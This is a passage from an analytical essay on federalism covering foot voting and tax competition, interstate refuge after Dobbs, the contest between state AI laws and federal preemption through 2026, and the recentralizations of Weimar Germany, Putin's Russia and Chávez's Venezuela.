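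Exit can also strengthen voice. Hirschman concluded in 1993 that the flight of East Germans through Hungary in 1989 had encouraged protest among those who stayed. James Buchanan, in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (1996), argues that people can benefit from other governments without moving, because they can see that things are done differently elsewhere. He calls this "virtual exit" and thinks that what Eastern Europeans saw of Western life was critical to the revolutions of 1989. But East Germany's exodus was sudden and impossible to hide, and people who leave one family at a time, over decades, are less likely to set off a revolt.

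The hope that exit would restrain rulers is much older than these theories. Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), traces it to the eighteenth century, when more wealth became movable. The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that the refuge America offered would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened". Hirschman noted that by his own time capital flight was making needed reforms harder. Wealthy people can threaten to move their money to restrain a tyrant, but also to stop a government from taxing them to pay for schools.

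### Competition as a limit on taxation

Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), welcomed that threat because they assumed the worst about governments. Their imagined ruler, Leviathan, wants the largest possible surplus, S, which is revenue R minus the spending on public services G that the ruler cannot avoid:

S = R − G

If the ruler must spend a fixed share *a* of revenue R on services, the surplus is S = (1 − *a*)R. A government that collects $100 million and has to spend 70 percent of it on services keeps $30 million. If people can move at no cost and do not care where they live, any government that keeps a surplus will lose residents to one that offers the same services for less. Competition will then push the surplus to zero.

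People do care where they live, though, and this lets governments overcharge them. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan observed that governments can exploit people more in places with sunny beaches or oil than in "pedestrian" ones. They therefore also wanted constitutional limits on taxes, especially national taxes, because leaving a country is harder than moving within it.

Brennan and Buchanan also predicted that governments would try to stop competing. States could have the national government collect a uniform tax, share out the proceeds and penalize any state that undercut the others. They compared this to a business cartel, and opposed revenue sharing for that reason. By their argument, American states have less reason to compete for residents because they rely on national grants instead of raising all their own money.

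Somin's *Libertarianism and Federalism* (2014) cites comparisons that fit this prediction. Federations whose subnational governments raise much of their own revenue tend to have lower public spending, while those whose subnational governments depend on national funds tend to spend even more than unitary countries. But low spending is liberty only in a libertarian's sense, since the size of a government doesn't determine whether it jails its critics.

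### Better informed with their feet

Somin argues more broadly that people choose more freely and carefully when deciding where to live than when voting. An American has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, according to Somin's *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2014). Nobody would say people had religious freedom if they had only a 1 in 60 million chance of choosing their religion. By contrast, a person or family can usually carry out a decision about where to live.

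This also gives foot voters a reason to get the facts right. Just after the 2010 election, only 42 percent of Americans knew that Republicans had won the House but not the Senate. In the early twentieth century, poor Black southerners, many with little schooling, learned that conditions were better in the North even though southern governments tried to keep them from finding out.

Somin is persuasive about incentives, but people choosing a state cannot pick its policies one by one. A family cannot combine Vermont's laws with Texas's house prices. Somin also points out that foot voters often don't need to know whether a government caused the good conditions they see. That makes their choice easier, but it weakens the pressure on governments, since a state with warm winters may gain residents even if it is badly run.

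### Whom the threat of leaving protects

Moving costs determine how much bad government people will put up with. Suppose moving would cost a household $20,000, including the truck and lost work, and the household discounts future money at 5 percent a year. Losing $1,000 a year permanently is equivalent to losing $1,000 ÷ 0.05, or $20,000, today, so the household stays unless bad government costs it more than $1,000 a year. If it expects the next election to end the problem in four years, it will tolerate losses of up to about $5,640 a year. Exit therefore protects people only weakly against a short period of abuse, even a severe one.

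Landowners can be unable to escape a local tax by leaving, even when moving is free. Suppose a town puts a permanent tax of $1,000 a year on each house and wastes the money. At a 5% interest rate, buyers will offer $20,000 less for a house there, so owners lose the equivalent of $20,000 today whether they stay or sell. Caplan, in *Standing Tiebout on His Head* (2001), concludes that flawed elections are then the only real check on local governments. Powell, in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government* (2004), extends the argument from the property tax to most other taxes on property owners. Property prices do seem to respond to poor government. *On the Political Economy of Land Value Capitalization* reports lower property values in cities that pay their public workers significantly more than similar workers earn in other cities.

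Homeowners are less trapped when a government persecutes a particular group. If a state mistreats members of one religion, buyers of other religions will still pay full price for those members' houses. The owners can leave with their money, unless so many sell at once that prices fall, or buyers exploit their fear to pay less.

Exit therefore protects renters, young people and workers who can earn a living anywhere the most. Buchanan argues that their ability to leave also protects everyone else, because a government afraid of losing a few residents has to treat all residents better. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* supports part of this argument with a survey of more than 500 households, which suggests that a small group of well-informed movers may be enough to make local governments compete.

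Many households may have to leave before a tax increase loses money. If 10,000 households each pay $5,000 in tax, the government collects $50 million. Raising the tax to $5,500 brings in more unless at least 910 households leave, about 9 percent. That number is higher if the government saves money by serving fewer people, and lower if those leaving paid a large share of the taxes. But a government that can tell who is likely to leave may treat only those people well. It could, for example, improve the neighborhoods of mobile professionals and neglect everyone else. Buchanan's argument therefore works best for laws that have to apply to everyone equally.

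### How many people move

In 2023 about 7.5 million Americans, a little over 2 percent of the population, lived in a different state than they had a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Moves between states have become less common since the 1980s, and many are for work or family. Somin argues that a move for work may still be partly a choice of government, because a state's taxes and regulations affect its job market. That is reasonable, but it makes foot voting hard to measure, because almost any move could count.

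In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues examined the tax records of every American who reported an income of at least $1 million in any year from 1999 to 2011. About 2.4 percent of them moved to another state in a typical year, compared with 2.9 percent of all taxpayers. Taxes influenced where some of them moved, but the effect was small.

Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found a somewhat stronger response to California's 2012 tax increase of up to three percentage points on high incomes. They estimated that, beyond the usual departures, 0.8 percent of residents in the new top bracket left. California lost about 45 percent of the expected extra revenue in the first year, but mostly because high earners who stayed reported less income.

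People also move in response to changes in their rights. In 2022 the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* let states ban abortion. In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (2025), Daniel Dench and colleagues compared Postal Service address changes in states with bans to those in a weighted group of other states that had followed similar trends. They estimated that by about a year after the ruling, total bans were causing the states that had them to lose, together, more than 36,000 residents a quarter. The effect was small, at fewer than one resident in a thousand each quarter, and Texas continued to grow.

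American figures do not support the common objection that the poorest people move least. Somin cites census data showing that households with incomes under $5,000 were twice as likely as the whole population to move between states, and Young and colleagues also found the highest rates among the poorest taxpayers. But some of these people are students, and others move because they have lost a job or a home, so their high rates of moving do not show that poor people are able to choose a better government.

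State and local governments also make moving harder. *Stuck! The Law and Economics of Residential Stagnation* describes land-use laws that limit entry to prosperous places, licensing rules that make some workers requalify when they move, and differences in benefit rules that discourage people from leaving poor places. Towns have a financial reason to keep poorer families out, because a household in a small house may pay less property tax than its services cost. Calabrese, Epple and Romano, in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (2011), calculated that property taxes eliminate most of the potential gains from having many local governments. A flat tax per household would solve the problem in their model, but it would take the largest share of income from the poor.

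### Refuge and the reach of the state left behind

Whether people can find refuge in another state depends on national rules about travel and how far each state's power extends, as Seth Kreimer argued in *Federalism and Freedom*. California, for example, once made it a crime to bring a poor person into the state. In *Edwards v. California* (1941), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven his unemployed brother-in-law there from Texas. In 1999 the Court stopped California from limiting new residents' welfare payments during their first year to what their former state would have paid.

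Abortion is the hardest recent test of these rules, because most patients who leave their state return home within a few days. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, estimated that about 155,000 people crossed state lines for an abortion in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2020. A short trip costs much less than a permanent move, but many people still could not travel. Suzanne Bell and colleagues estimated in 2025 that bans in fourteen states had led to about 22,000 additional births, with larger effects among younger women and those without a college degree.

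The right to travel to another state for an abortion has mostly held so far. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in *Dobbs*, wrote separately that a state could not bar its residents from making the trip. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled that Alabama could not prosecute groups for helping people travel. But in December 2024 an appeals court let Idaho enforce much of a law against taking minors for abortions while hiding it from their parents.

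States have also disagreed about doctors who treat out-of-state patients remotely. New York is one of several states with "shield laws" protecting doctors who prescribe abortion pills by telephone or video to patients in states with bans. Louisiana indicted a New York doctor, Margaret Carpenter, in January 2025, and in February a Texas judge ordered her to pay more than $100,000. New York's governor refused to extradite her, and a county clerk refused to register the Texas judgment.

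National law both helps and threatens Carpenter. The Constitution requires states to return people who flee from justice, but she had not fled Louisiana. It also generally requires states to honor each other's court judgments, so New York had to argue that the Texas judgment against her was an exception. Her prescriptions relied on the Food and Drug Administration's 2021 decision to stop requiring an in-person visit, which another administration or a court could reverse. New York can shelter its doctors from Texas more easily than from a change in national drug rules.

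Refuge also depends on what the home state can find out. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, used license-plate cameras run by the company Flock Safety to search for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. According to the news site 404 Media, the search covered more than 83,000 cameras, including some in Illinois and Washington, where abortion was legal. The sheriff said the woman's family was worried about her safety. Records later showed that officers had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Texas law does not allow charges against the patient, but it does allow them against people who help her.

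An officer would once have had to ask police in Illinois or Washington to look for the car, and they could have refused. The shared network made their agreement unnecessary. Medical records can also reveal where a patient has been. A 2024 federal rule limited the use of these records in investigations of lawful reproductive care, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in June 2025.

Automated tracing could make such investigations much more common. In cases from 2000 to 2020 collected by the legal group If/When/How, police usually learned from a medical worker or an acquaintance that someone had ended a pregnancy. Software that combined travel, phone and purchase records could flag likely trips without an informant, and national databases could extend the search to people who had moved away permanently. When the Texas officer ran the search, Illinois already barred the use of its license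 plate data to enforce other states' abortion laws. Flock responded by blocking searches there that mentioned abortion, but an officer could avoid the filter by typing a different reason.

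## Competition between states' laws, from Brandeis to the fight over AI rules

A state's laws can affect people in other states. Legislatures copy each other and compete for the same businesses, and a company that has to change a product for one large state may change it for everyone. As a result, legal protections can spread or weaken across states. State laws on AI are the latest example, and since 2025 the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them.

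### States as laboratories

In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let officials refuse a license to a new ice seller if existing ones could meet the demand. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The law he voted to uphold protected established ice companies from competitors, so his argument applies to bad policies as well as good ones.

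Other states can learn from a state's policy experiment only if they can tell what would have happened without it. They need similar states that kept the old rule, comparable measurements, and enough cases to detect a difference. The policy's effects also have to stay mostly inside the state that tried it.

Even then, legislators have to be willing to copy a success. The political scientist Craig Volden found in 2006 that states tended to copy children's health insurance programs that had succeeded in covering more poor children. But Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim, who traced more than 700 state policies over seven decades, found that the best predictor of how policies spread was distance until 2000 and has been political alignment since. Legislatures that mainly copy their allies will miss much of what the other party's states have learned.

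### Delaware and the race to the bottom

A race to the bottom is competition in which governments weaken protections to attract business or taxpayers. In 1974, William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the national agency that regulates the stock market, accused Delaware of leading one. An American company can incorporate in a state where it does no other business, and that state's law then governs how its managers must treat shareholders. Delaware raised about a quarter of its tax revenue from companies incorporated there. Managers had a large say in where to incorporate, so Cary thought the state had a strong incentive to favor them over shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

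Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would notice laws that hurt them. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and its state's law lets managers divert $1 million of that. Investors who know this will pay about a tenth less for the shares. The company then raises less money, and a rival can buy it cheaply and replace the managers. On this view, managers have reason to prefer states whose laws investors trust, so competition should improve the law.

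Share prices offer a test of these arguments. Robert Daines compared thousands of public companies from 1981 to 1996 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian later found an advantage of only 2 to 3 percent in the early 1990s, which was limited to smaller companies and disappeared after 1996. Neither study found that Delaware companies were worth less, as Cary's argument predicts, but Subramanian's results give little support to Winter's argument either.

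Winter's reply works only if the people a law harms can respond by paying less. People who live downwind of a factory cannot do that, so pollution is a harder test. David Konisky examined how strictly states enforced national air, water and waste laws between 1985 and 2000. He found that states followed both increases and decreases in enforcement by the states they competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, they would follow only the decreases. This is good evidence against a general race, although national minimum standards may have prevented one.

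### The California effect

David Vogel, another political scientist, described the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995). In what he called the California effect, a large jurisdiction's stricter rule spreads because firms adopt it everywhere. He based the idea on California's limits on car exhaust, which carmakers learned to meet and other states and the national government later adopted.

The effect depends on a market too large for firms to abandon and a product that is costly to make in two versions. The rule must also apply to the product itself. An exhaust limit applies to every car sold in California, wherever the factory is. A higher minimum wage does not spread this way, because a carmaker can pay it in California and pay less in Ohio. Vogel added that firms already meeting a strict rule often want their competitors to face it too.

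The European Union's 2018 privacy law allowed a strong test of whether a law changes behavior outside its jurisdiction, because many websites outside Europe did not have to obey it. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law took effect and six months afterward. Websites, including those the law did not bind, substantially reduced their connections to outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and tracking companies. Some of the change may have come from a scandal that spring over Facebook's handling of personal data. One drawback was that Google lost less business than smaller suppliers and gained market share.

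A strict state rule can spread only while federal law allows it. Congress gave California special authority to regulate car exhaust, but in 2025 it voted to revoke federal approval for three of the state's vehicle rules, including one phasing out most new gasoline cars.

### What California and New York require of AI developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

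These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

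New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. RAISE takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

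California clearly meets Vogel's first condition. Its economy is larger than those of all but a few countries, and several of the leading AI companies are based there. Training a frontier model twice would also be extremely expensive. But the laws have little to do with Vogel's other two conditions, because they regulate the developer's plans and disclosures, and a company may be able to comply without changing its model. The plans reach the rest of the country simply because anyone can read them once they are public. Incident reports go to the state that requires them, so they do not automatically reach other states.

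It is also hard to say how much of this disclosure California caused. Several large developers had published safety plans before SB 53, and European rules were already pushing them to write similar ones.

Other state AI laws have less effect outside their states. Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending, and a bank could apply its rules only to Coloradans. Minnesota banned software that makes fake nude images of real people, and a company could switch it off just for users in Minnesota.

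### The attempts to displace state laws

The first attempt, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years without replacing it with a national rule. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after state lawmakers, attorneys general and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Republicans revived the idea that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress did not enact it.

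President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to federal broadband money left over after paying for new networks. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) cites Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying the order is legally weak because a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

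The order could still threaten states with lawsuits and lost money. As of mid-June, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld any money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But lawsuits had already begun. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law on April 9, and the Justice Department asked to join on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it tried to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity.

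Colorado replaced the law on May 14, before any court had ruled on it. The new version relies mainly on notifying people and drops many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit probably did not cause the rewrite, though it may have hurried the legislature. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when signing the original law, and a working group he convened helped draft the narrower version, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The legislature had already postponed the original law once, in 2025. The replacement takes effect in January 2027, but enforcement was suspended and the case was still open in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

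xAI has done worse elsewhere. A district court refused to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In Minnesota the Justice Department again supported the company, but a judge declined in September to suspend the ban on fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay, since it had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, and on the absence of irreparable harm. The ruling therefore says little about whether such laws violate free speech. xAI has appealed that decision too.

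The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, took another approach in July by seeking comments on a policy statement in which it claimed that national law implicitly displaces a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the law the commission used as its example. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and no court had endorsed the commission's theory.

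Congress, which does have the power to displace state law, has become more cautious since the moratorium failed. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models but not on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Members of both parties criticized it. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has a narrower ban that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law as the targets.

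Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed overriding state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from her office. By mid-September, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

On November 19, two House groups proposed leaving stronger state laws in place. Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which national law would displace only weaker state rules. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined a separate bill that Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of these bills had become law at the start of December 2026, and any that do not pass before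 the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), though Trump can still veto what they pass.

### Whether pressure alone deters states

Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, argue that the administration does not need a statute to limit state AI regulation. Under what they call "managed federalism," states keep their legal authority, but the prospect of lawsuits and lost federal funding discourages legislators from using it. Courts are poorly placed to correct this because they can strike down an order or an unlawful grant condition, but they cannot rule on a bill that nobody passed.

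Ko and Stroud's clearest example is from Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed safety and disclosure duties for AI developers. The bill won unanimous support in committee, then failed after national officials and industry opposed it. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media stalled after the December order. Ko and Stroud took part in the early discussions of that proposal and say only that the order may partly explain why it stalled. They also cite reports of similar pressure in Missouri and Louisiana, and xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

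Most bills fail in any year, so a few stalled ones cannot establish how much the order mattered. The broader record suggests that it did not deter legislators from introducing bills. A policy director at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, with Republicans among the sponsors. Ko and Stroud anticipate this objection and reply that the total can rise even as the most ambitious bills, especially those regulating frontier developers, decline.

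But states have passed such rules. Hochul signed RAISE about a week after the order, and Illinois legislators approved their frontier law almost unanimously in 2026, with a requirement for independent audits that California's law lacks. Legislators did retreat from broader laws on bias, but partly because governors had already vetoed or derailed them.

A weaker version of the argument fits the evidence better. The order may have deterred the president's allies while barely affecting his opponents. Apart from Colorado, where the rewrite probably had other causes, the states in Ko and Stroud's examples all had Republican legislatures, and a Republican legislator who defies a Republican president risks more than a Democrat does. A proper test would compare how many developer bills advanced before and after the order, in states with a lot of broadband money at stake and states with little. The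 Utah case shows that pressure from Washington can help stop a bill, but there are too few examples to tell how often it does.

### One national rule or many state rules

Catastrophic risk is a good reason to set a national minimum for AI rules. A model developed in Texas could help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, so a state that does nothing exposes the others and fails Brandeis's condition that an experiment should not endanger the rest of the country. But this risk does not by itself justify stopping a state from requiring more than the minimum.

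Supporters of a single rule have two further arguments, the first of which is cost. Blackburn wants "one federal rulebook for AI" because she says a different rule in every state holds back innovation, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Differing rules are a serious problem for small companies that use AI in many states, but much less serious for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act reserves its main duties for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years, and those companies can afford to file three similar reports. The bill would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, and differences between state laws probably cost those businesses more.

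The second argument is about self-government. If the California effect works, Californians set rules for Texans, who cannot vote in California. This matters little when a rule only makes a company publish its safety plan, but it would matter far more if California decided what a model could output about politics or medicine and developers applied that decision everywhere. A national law would at least come from Congress, which Texans help elect.

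The first argument for the states is that they acted before Congress did. California had a frontier law in force while Congress was still circulating drafts, and the drafts borrowed from it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the June proposal as making the leading state laws into national standards. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have prevented states from writing the laws that Congress later used as models.

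States' value as laboratories is more doubtful here. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a good law halves it. Over ten years, the law cuts the chance of at least one disaster from about 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent, so most likely no disaster happens with or without it. State experiments can show what compliance costs and whether companies file useful reports, but probably not which law prevents catastrophes.

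A better reason to keep state laws is that they still apply if national officials fail to act. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 in several ways, with yearly independent audits, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a power to suspend a dangerous model. It would also let state attorneys general enforce its rules. But a Commerce Department official would write the minimum requirements for safety plans, and if a later appointee weakened them, states could not add their own. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge supports the bill because its sponsors narrowed the override to catastrophic risk, according to the Office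 of Rep. Lori Trahan.

A national floor would keep the states as a backup while protecting people in states that have no law. But companies would still face more than one rule, and someone would have to decide which state laws are stronger than the national one. If the national law required a detailed incident report within 72 hours and a state required a brief one within 24, a court could reasonably call either one more protective. Congress could avoid that comparison by letting states add duties without replacing the national ones. The company would then file both reports.

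## Federations whose national governments took power back

When a national government overrides a state's law, the state still has its elected leaders, its police and the rest of its laws. Germany's national government took those as well between 1932 and 1934, as did Russia's between 2000 and 2004 and Venezuela's mostly after 2008. Political scientists call it recentralization when a national government takes back powers, money or appointments that subnational governments held.

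### Prussia, July 1932

Prussia was the largest German state, with almost two-thirds of the country's people. A coalition led by the Social Democrats governed it and commanded 90,000 police officers. In *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, Dyzenhaus (1997) calls this coalition "the most important base of institutional resistance" to the Nazis.

The coalition lost its majority in April 1932. The Nazis and Communists together won 219 of the 423 seats in Prussia's parliament but would not work with each other. Nobody else could form a majority, so the old ministers stayed on as caretakers. Before the election they had changed the rules so that a new prime minister needed an absolute majority. This helped keep the Nazis out of office, but it left Prussia with a government that most voters had just voted against.

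The German chancellor, Franz von Papen, was a conservative who governed through presidential decrees, and he wanted to remove Prussia's ministers. On June 14 his government lifted a ban on the SA, Hitler's paramilitary force, and two weeks later it barred the states from imposing their own bans. Street battles followed, including one on July 17 that killed 17 people in Altona, near Hamburg. President Paul von Hindenburg had already signed a decree against Prussia on July 14, leaving it undated so that Papen could choose when to use it.

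Papen chose to act on July 20. The *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932) made him commissioner for Prussia and let him dismiss its ministers and put his own people in charge of their ministries. A second decree that day gave the army control of the police in and around Berlin. Carl Severing, Prussia's interior minister, had told Papen that he would "yield only to force", and that afternoon he let a newly appointed police chief and two officers lead him out of his office.

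The Social Democrats' leaders had decided four days earlier not to fight. Madison had imagined a state militia that outnumbered the national army by about 20 to one, but Prussia had nine police officers for every ten soldiers in the national army, and the soldiers were better armed. A general strike had defeated a military coup in 1920, but with millions out of work in 1932, the party's leaders did not think another strike was feasible. They feared a civil war and, as Dyzenhaus explains, were committed to acting legally. So they sued, and Bavaria and Baden joined them.

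On July 25 the constitutional court refused to suspend the decree while it heard the case. Three months later it ruled that Prussia had violated none of its duties, but that the president could still temporarily place its ministries under a commissioner to restore order. The deposed ministers kept little more than the right to represent Prussia in national bodies such as the Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments. By the time of the ruling, Papen had replaced the state's top administrators and police commanders.

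Dyzenhaus thinks a ruling against Papen in October might have had little direct effect, but would have damaged the appearance of legality that Papen and Hindenburg both wanted and made Hitler's later takeover look more legally doubtful. Nobody can test this, but the court probably had a better chance to help in July, when most of Prussia's officials were still in their posts and could have obeyed an order to ignore the commissioner.

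### The other German states, 1933 and 1934

Papen's takeover of Prussia ended up helping Hitler, whom he had hoped to tame. When Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of Prussia's interior ministry and police. A week later the *Ordinance of the President to Restore Organized Government in Prussia* (1933) gave the commissioner the powers the court had left to the deposed ministers.

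*The "Machtergreifung"*, an entry on the Nazi takeover of Bavaria in the encyclopedia Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, points out that Hitler still needed the other states because Germany had no national police force. On February 28, after a fire in the national parliament building, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties and let the national government take over a state's powers to restore order. In early March, the government used the decree to install commissioners in the states the Nazis did not yet control.

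Bavaria held out longest. Its leaders had objected strongly to the takeover of Prussia, and Hindenburg had assured them that he planned no commissioner for Bavaria. But the governing Catholic party and the Social Democrats were too hostile to each other to form a coalition against the Nazis. On March 9, during a mass SA demonstration in Munich, Nazi leaders demanded that Prime Minister Heinrich Held hand power to Franz von Epp. Held refused and asked for help from Berlin and from the army in Munich, but got none. The national interior minister appointed Epp anyway, in a telegram that reached Held's government at 8:45 that evening. Officially, Epp could only keep public order, but he put his own commissioners into the ministries, and within a week he was acting prime minister.

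The legal changes came after the Nazis had control of the police:

- **March 31, 1933.** The *Preliminary Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* (1933) dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had just elected. It refilled them according to the national election of March 5, leaving out the Communists. The law promised not to affect state legislatures as institutions.
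- **April 7, 1933.** The *Second Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* (1933) created governors, nominated by Hitler, who could appoint and dismiss state governments. It also banned votes of no confidence. In Prussia, Hitler held these powers himself.
- **January 30, 1934.** The *Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire* (1934) abolished the state parliaments and transferred the states' powers to the national government.
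- **February 14, 1934.** The *Law About the Abolishment of the Senate* (1934) closed the Reichsrat.

The Reichsrat had consented unanimously to the law of January 30. Its members represented the state governments, which by then were chosen by Hitler and his governors. The states' right to consent to constitutional changes did not protect them once they could no longer choose their own leaders.

### Russia, 2000 to 2004

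Russia's government took power back more slowly, and mostly through ordinary laws. In the 1990s President Boris Yeltsin had signed separate treaties with 46 of the 89 regions, and some regions kept most of the taxes collected there. Elected governors sat in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, where they could obstruct laws and had immunity from prosecution. Many governors ran their regions undemocratically, and many regional laws contradicted national ones, so there were legitimate reasons to want more central control.

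Vladimir Putin began with the national government's own staff in Russia's regions. Prosecutors, tax inspectors and police chiefs formally worked for Moscow, but many depended on governors for offices, housing or extra pay. In May 2000, six days after his inauguration, Putin grouped the regions into seven districts and appointed an envoy to each to bring these officials back under national control. Five of the seven came from the army, the police or the security services. A year later, he no longer needed the governors' consent to appoint regional police chiefs.

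Putin also removed the governors from the Federation Council. Under a law of August 2000, they and the heads of regional legislatures had to give up their seats to full-time representatives by January 2002. The governors rejected the bill at first, but the lower house had the votes to override them, so they accepted a version that let them leave more slowly. Another law let the president dismiss governors who kept breaking national law after a court had ruled against them.

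Russia's regions also lost money. They had kept 15 percent of the value-added tax, but from 2001 the national government took all of it. Regional and local governments' share of public revenue, before grants, fell from about half in the late 1990s to a little over a third by the mid-2000s.

The governors might have resisted these changes together, but Yeltsin's treaties had given some regions privileges that the others lacked and had no reason to defend. Many governors had also backed the losing side in the 1999 parliamentary election and wanted to make peace with the popular new president. Defying him was also risky. In October 2000 a court struck Kursk's governor, Alexander Rutskoi, off the ballot hours before voting began.

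The governors' party merged with Putin's in December 2001 to form United Russia, which held two-thirds of the lower house after the 2003 election. A 2001 law required every party to have branches in more than half the regions, so a governor could no longer build a regional party.

Putin's last step was to end the election of governors. In September 2004 terrorists seized a school in Beslan, and more than 330 people died. Ten days after the siege ended, Putin proposed that the president nominate governors and that regional legislatures confirm them. The president could dissolve a legislature that kept rejecting his nominee. Elected governors had little to do with the failures at Beslan. Few of them objected to the plan, though. Many were nearing their term limits, and an appointment would let them stay in office. Putin reappointed most of the governors whose cases came up first.

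### Venezuela after 2008

Venezuela's states had less power to lose. Presidents appointed the state governors until 1989. Voters then began electing them, but the states still gained almost no control over revenue, courts or elections, according to Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*. Supporters of President Hugo Chávez expanded the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, and by 2006 they controlled both the court and the National Electoral Council.

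Chávez's government used this control to decide who could run for office. The electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates before the 2008 state and local elections, citing charges of corruption. The opposition still won five governorships and the mayoralty of greater Caracas, so the government took away much of what the winners were supposed to manage.

In March 2009 Venezuela's National Assembly let the national government take back ports, airports and highways from the states. Chávez sent the armed forces to occupy ports, including those in Carabobo and Zulia, two states that had opposition governors and had earned money from the ports. In April the Assembly created the post of head of government for the capital, to be appointed by the president. This official took over most of the budget of Antonio Ledezma, the elected opposition mayor, who stayed in office with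 few responsibilities.

The national government also created rivals to elected officials elsewhere. It redirected money to communal councils, which were neighborhood bodies that it controlled and that could provide services without the governor or mayor. After Chávez's ally Elías Jaua lost the 2012 election for governor of Miranda, the government put him in charge of a development corporation for the same state, which gave residents who needed a road or a clinic a reason to ask him for it.

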